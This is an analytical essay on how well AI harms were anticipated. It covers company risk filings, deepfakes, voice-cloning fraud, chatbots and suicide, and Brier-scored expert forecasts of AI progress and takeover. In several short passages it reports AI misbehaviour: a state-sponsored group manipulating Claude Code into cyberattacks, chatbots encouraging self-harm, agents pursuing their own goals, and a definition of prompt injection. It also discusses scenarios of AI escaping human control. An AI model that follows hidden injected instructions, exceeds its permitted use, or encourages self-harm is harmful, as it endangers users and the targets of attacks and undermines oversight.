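Listed companies also publish lists of AI risks, because US securities law requires them to warn investors about anything that could significantly affect the company. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in AI incidents. They used language models to sort the warnings and the incidents into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could then check the company's filings from before and after the event.

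In 45% of these cases, the company had already warned about that type of risk. In 5% it warned only afterwards, and in 50% it gave no such warning before or after. The table gives the share of incidents with no such warning for each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Earlier incidents | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, system failures and security flaws | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Stereotypes and toxic content | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
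| Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of harm covered by a warning in the filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The filings contained no warning that matched another incident that month, in which changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

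The small number of risks that companies list doesn't fully explain the gap. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 29% of the harms in the bottom row matched an earlier warning, compared with 1% in the real data. But companies may have foreseen these harms and left them out, because filings are meant to protect investors, and harm to Turkish journalism may never cost Alphabet much.

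The improvement in the other rows is also less impressive than it looks, because almost half of the valid matches depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which may give investors little idea of what could go wrong. Individual scandals had hardly any effect on later filings. Of 82 discrimination incidents without a prior warning, only one led to a warning in the next filing. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents. The study leaves out private firms, including OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

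### Harms the early critics could have found

In their 2018 report, Whittaker and colleagues do not discuss sexual deepfakes, fraud with cloned voices, chatbots that encourage self-harm, or software agents that act beyond their instructions, all harms that have since become prominent. Their ten recommendations concern governments, companies, universities and the people who challenge them, and none covers private individuals who use AI against each other.

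In late 2017, a year before the report, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was already posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Whittaker and colleagues came closest to the subject when they criticised IBM for using police footage of thousands of New Yorkers, without their permission, to develop a search by skin colour and ethnicity. That complaint is also about using people's images without consent, but the offenders are a company and a police force.

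In the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, psychological harm from malicious use mostly meant pornographic images or videos made without the subjects' knowledge. Whenever the researchers could identify the program used to "undress" someone, it was based on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. They give no separate count of these cases. Mengesha and colleagues think sexual deepfakes are now so common that population surveys would measure them better than incident reports. The technology already existed when the early critics were writing, but they missed this harm because they were looking at institutions.

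Voice cloning is a less clear case. In 2017 a start-up called Lyrebird published imitations of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. They still sounded artificial, but it was easy to foresee that swindlers could use better ones. A separate 2018 report on the malicious use of AI did consider such fraud, whereas the main voice system in Whittaker and colleagues' report was the British one behind the mistaken visa cancellations.

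In 2025, the FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite. These complaints can involve fake videos and images as well as voices, so they give only a rough idea of losses from voice cloning. The true losses could be much larger, because in older surveys fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to the government or a consumer organisation.

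### Harms that needed better technology

Companion chatbots existed in 2018, but they were too clumsy for most people to confide in. Whittaker and colleagues did write about related practices, noting that companies were trying to make voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri detect users' emotions and had patented ways to target advertising based on people's mental health. They also objected to experiments on children. The education company Pearson had inserted psychological messages into its learning software to see how 9,000 students would respond, without telling them or their parents. None of them seems to have expected that millions of people would choose to tell a computer about their despair. Brent Mittelstadt's 2016 list included gradual changes in how people understand the world, but that is too vague to count as a prediction.

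OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal plans or intent. Based on the December 2025 figure of around 850 million weekly users, that would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. Many of them may have been in distress before they opened the program, so the number indicates how many people at risk the chatbot's answers could affect, not how many it harmed.

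Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 12 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2025, up from 4 million in 2024. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million of the 2025 conversations, compared with 2.4 million the year before. The share of conversations with harmful answers therefore fell from 60% to 33%. Both percentages are probably too high, because they rely on OpenAI's tests of deliberately difficult conversations. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, and only six of them were about individual people. Even if the estimate of 4 million is very rough, the database evidently records only a tiny fraction of these harmful conversations.

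Software agents, which carry out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision, barely existed in 2018 outside a few specialised uses such as financial trading. The AI Incident Database includes a sudden market crash caused by a trading algorithm. Whittaker and colleagues had also warned about companies that release untested systems and leave the public to bear the risk. That warning applies to agents, but it is about how companies behave rather than about software that exceeds its instructions.

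In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had manipulated its programming agent, Claude Code, into attacking technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies with little human involvement. The agent went beyond what Anthropic allows, but it did what the attackers wanted. Software pursuing goals of its own, which is a different problem, accounted for less than 1% (fewer than nine) of the incidents that Rao and colleagues classified. Their data stop in January 2025, when few people left agents to work alone, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens now. A year later Meta was warning its investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". Prompt injection, which could be tried on hardly any software in 2018, means hiding instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows a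 stranger's commands.

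## How dated forecasts about AI have scored

A forecast can be scored only if it has a deadline and a threshold that people with opposite views would apply in the same way. Hardly any of the accountability worries of 2015 to 2018 had either. Researchers' catalogues and companies' filings list kinds of harm without saying when to expect them or how much of each. Other people did give dates and probabilities for events in AI, though mostly for what the technology would be able to do, and enough of those dates have passed to check their forecasts.

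### Turning a worry into a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to an event that happens, 30% to one that doesn't, and 10% to another that happens. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, which average 0.31. This forecaster was on the right side of 50% two times out of three but would have done better by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25, because squaring gives confident mistakes extra weight.

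A worry can be scored only if it is stated as a forecast with a specific event, a deadline and a probability. For the crash dilemma, a forecaster could have written in 2016: "There is a 40% chance that by the end of 2024, a US federal agency will report that a driverless car hit one person because its software chose to spare another. The forecast is void if driverless cars have driven fewer than 50 million miles by then." Waymo's cars alone had driven about that far by the deadline, and no agency had reported such a case. The forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.16, and a colleague who had said 5% would get 0.0025, where lower is better.

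The rewritten version covers less than the original worry. It leaves out any dilemma that nobody investigated, and it can't settle whether programmers ought to have a rule. It also counts a warning as wrong if the warning prevented the harm. But it would have required the forecaster to state how often the dilemma would occur, and the surveys contained no such estimate.

### What 352 experts expected in 2016

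In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, asked leading machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. She got 352 replies, according to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. For each task, they estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged which of 32 tasks AI could do by February 2023. The experts' median answers implied about nine, and Levermore counted ten. The table shows seven of the tasks, with the probability of each under Levermore's method.

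| Task | Years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Probability used | Done by February 2023? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | No | 0.25 |
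| Transcribe speech as well as people | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Write simple Python programs | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 10, 50, 90 | 10% | No | 0.01 |

Two scores for this survey are in circulation, 0.19 and a corrected 0.21. Levermore published the first on 1 March 2023 and revised it two days later, after readers disputed some of the judgements. The new figure matches the full table in the corrected version, where six tasks have a squared gap of 0.81, seven have 0.25 and 19 have 0.01, for a total of 6.80, or 0.21 per task. Almost the whole difference between the two scores comes from one task, explaining a computer's moves in a game. Levermore first judged that AI couldn't do this and then that it could, which changed the squared gap from 0.01 to 0.81.

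A score of 0.21 is only modestly good. Someone who knew that AI would achieve ten of the 32 tasks, but not which ten, could have said 31% for every task and also scored 0.21. The experts did know something about which tasks were easier, since shuffling their probabilities among the tasks at random would worsen the score to about 0.27 on average. The method is a little unfair to them because it rounds most probabilities down. An expert who gave a task a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten is counted as saying 10% at five and a half years.

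A repeat of the survey makes the 2016 result look partly lucky. In the summer of 2022, Grace put the same questions to a mostly new group. According to Alexander, ChatGPT came out about three months later and could do five of the tasks, which this group had expected to take between four and ten years. They also expected AI to master poker in 2027, although it had done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that experts give whatever delay sounds reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of the year, which would explain why their 2016 forecasts looked better than their 2022 ones.

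The experts' forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. In 2016, they said AI would have an even chance of writing a Top 40 song in ten years, but when asked how likely it was within ten years, they said 27.5%. A forecaster who would give both answers will get a different Brier score depending on which question the survey included.

The 2016 group gave AI a 10% chance of proving theorems fit for top journals within ten years and an even chance within fifty. AI was doing this by 2026. That doesn't refute the 10% forecast, but anyone who planned around the fifty-year date expected it about forty years too late.

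The experts forecast when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Their median date for writing a good high-school history essay was 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right, but nobody asked them how many pupils would hand in such essays as their own work.

### Malicious uses predicted in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the best early list of criminal and military dangers. In it, 26 researchers at universities, think tanks and companies considered technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They described their scenarios as "not intended to be definitive forecasts" and gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a score. Five of their predictions are nevertheless specific enough to compare with events.

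**Automated hacking.** The program that won a 2016 US government contest between hacking programs did badly against human experts. In the final of a successor contest in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones. That same month Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent to extort money from at least 17 organisations, and in November it disclosed the state-sponsored campaign that used the same agent. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 report, had by then co-founded Anthropic. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* correctly predicted the method, but in one of its scenarios tens of millions of people each paid a ransom of €300, and no known AI-driven attack has come near that scale.

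**Tailored phishing.** "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted that AI would let attackers send carefully researched phishing emails, which trick people into giving up a password or opening a harmful link, in the large numbers previously possible only with crude ones. Fred Heiding and colleagues tested this on 101 participants in an experiment published in late 2024. Fully automated, personalised emails got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. AI could clearly write effective tailored phishing emails by 2025, but the resulting harm is much harder to measure because victims seldom know whether a person or a program wrote the message.

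**Cloned voices and fabricated video.** "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) said there was no obvious reason why imitation voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones, and predicted that people would use them for impersonation. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians. The FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI that year, which are better evidence of large-scale harm. This prediction has held up best, though the paper's scenario was about fake speeches by heads of state and the typical victim has been a private investor.

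**Drone attacks.** In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid 117 drones in lorries inside Russia and used them to damage bombers at several air bases. Cheap drones beat expensive defences, as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted in 2018. The paper also predicted that autonomy would let one person launch an attack with many drones, but Ukraine's president said this operation used as many operators as drones. A state at war carried out the attack, whereas some of the paper's gravest concerns were about individuals and small groups.

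**Personalised disinformation.** In another scenario, AI would target voters in swing districts with individual messages. Chatbots can now outdo champion debaters in a conversation about politics, but eight weeks of covert persuasion barely moved voters in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. There is no good evidence that the technology has decided an election.

These predictions would have been hard to check even with a deadline. Brundage and colleagues cited a survey at a hackers' conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The researchers knew of no publicly documented case at the time, but noted that investigators would struggle to tell AI from human labour or simple automation. A year later, respondents who had expected such attacks and those who had not could therefore both have claimed to be right.

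Brundage (2018), the report's lead author, had recently scored his own predictions about AI progress in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, getting a Brier score of 0.22. He had done best where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a subfield was "hot".

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Trend lines also helped the 421 people who took an online survey about what AI would do in 2025. Most had worked in or studied AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would go extremely badly. The research group Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

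| Question | When they answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing real software problems | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Score on a test of hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Score on a test of very hard mathematics | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

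Forecasters predicted AI test scores more accurately than anything in the wider world. They expected about half the revenue that AI companies reached, and more than three times as much public concern as polls found.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. The ratings describe what a model could help someone do rather than harm that occurred, but these forecasts are about as close to predicting harm as any that have been scored in this field. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI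 dropped the category.

Most other groups have also underestimated progress. A 2022 tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so.

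The same thing seems to be happening in 2026. In the spring, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a preview of an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey had closed.

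Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and then escaping human control. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's co-authors, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data had raised this estimate to about 75%.

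### An essay about 2026 and a retraction

Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, owes much of his reputation to "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he wrote in August 2021, before ChatGPT. He reviewed it with the journalist Clara Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026). He had predicted a boom in chatbots, models that write notes to themselves before answering, teams of AI agents that check each other's work, and American restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected the restrictions two years later than they came. He had also said that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He was too optimistic about how fast companies would build chip factories, and he expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in coding, mathematics and web research.

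Kokotajlo's largest error was his forecast of harm from AI propaganda. His essay predicted that this propaganda would grow rapidly from 2024, that partisan AI systems would seal people in filter bubbles, and that liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology by 2026. He now thinks he "basically missed this". He had expected technology companies to use AI to enforce their politics and their opponents to respond by building a separate internet, but many companies became more neutral or changed sides. He also considers it possible that propaganda is as influential as he predicted and nobody has noticed. There is no agreed measure of influence, so he cannot score this part of the essay.

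The journalist Dylan Matthews made the opposite mistake. After attending a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, Matthews argued in Vox that their preoccupation with the dangers of future AI was speculative and distracted them from global poverty and animal suffering. Matthews wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" in that article.

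Matthews describes the mistake as dismissing the possibility that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. It was not a failure to adopt one particular estimate of risk, since the people at the conference disagreed about the dangers and still do. Matthews had assumed that insurers, banks and mainstream computer scientists would be preparing for the danger if it were serious, but they turned out to be poor guides. Matthews now gives much more weight to the people who were worried in 2015, but still doubts some of their forecasts, such as economic growth of 30% a year.

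The retraction is candid, but Matthews now works for a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and most of the evidence in it is about growth in the technology and in investment. It cites a 2024 projection that AI infrastructure spending would reach $520 billion in 2026; the actual figure is heading for $650–700 billion. It lists no successful predictions of harm.

### Winners chosen afterwards

A striking record can also result from selection. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 11 of them will get at least nine right, and those 11 will seem perceptive to anyone who sees only their results. Kokotajlo's essay is much more detailed than ten yes-or-no answers, and he published it in advance, so pure luck is a poor explanation for its success. But readers went back to it because it had done well. Matthews says the same kind of speculation went badly wrong for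 the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists.

The remedy is to choose the forecasters before the results are known, as the expert surveys, the tournament and the 2025 survey did. Those forecasters have a less flattering record. They knew something about the pace of AI but often underestimated it, and they did no better than chance on the few questions closely related to harm.

Skill at predicting AI progress may not carry over to predicting harm, because harm also depends on how people use a capability and what others do to stop them. Kokotajlo foresaw the technology for mass propaganda but was wrong about its use. Forecasting what AI will be able to do still helps in anticipating harm, since nobody could have expected cloned-voice fraud without first expecting cloned voices.

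### Three views of the harm to come

The most alarming of the prominent current forecasts comes from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They think companies are not on track to make such systems safe, and they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

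Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the speed-up from AI alone would be only about 1.2 times.

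Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The group took the new evidence seriously and also distrusted the model, both reasonable responses to such a large surprise. Kokotajlo had already brought forward his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

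Kokotajlo concludes from the past that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". The record supports him on the speed of progress. He was more modest when asked how much his 2021 essay should count in favour of *AI 2027*, saying it should count for something but not everything, because the newer scenario depends on many more technological changes.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI could take over within six to 12 months. A single forecast of this kind is almost impossible to score usefully. If no takeover happens, someone who gave it a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01 and someone who gave it 1% gets 0.0001, and both can say they never thought it likely. The difference between 10% and 1% would still matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to order a pause.

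Arvind Narayanan, who criticised the debate over COMPAS as too narrow, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. They expect familiar dangers such as accidents, misuse and growing inequality, and want institutions that can absorb shocks. They conclude from past cases that an impressive ability can take many years to change how a hospital or court works, and that many of the tools that do harm there are simple statistical formulas. Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model and the judges who ignored their risk scores fit this view well.

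The nearly fivefold rise in the three companies' combined revenue in 2025 fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. METR's estimate challenges it more directly. An AI company can adopt its own products without waiting for regulators or retraining a workforce, so AI research may speed up long before hospitals change. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about most of the economy but wrong about the AI industry, on which the AI Futures Project's forecast depends.

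A third camp thinks existing harm should come first. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it focused on hypothetical risks and omitted the harm companies were already doing to people, for example by exploiting workers and spreading synthetic media. They wanted regulators to enforce transparency and hold the companies to account.

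This camp can point to robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair, where officials carried on despite early warnings or complaints. Its members conclude that governments lacked the will to act and that better forecasts would not have changed that. Their approach works best when victims already exist and helps less with a danger that has not yet harmed anyone. The AI Now report of 2018, written in much the same spirit, overlooked the private abusers who now appear so often in incident databases.

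They also have the easiest forecasts to write. Anyone who thinks false face-recognition matches are a growing problem could start from the 15 known wrongful arrests, pick a higher number, and give a probability that the total will reach it by the end of 2028.
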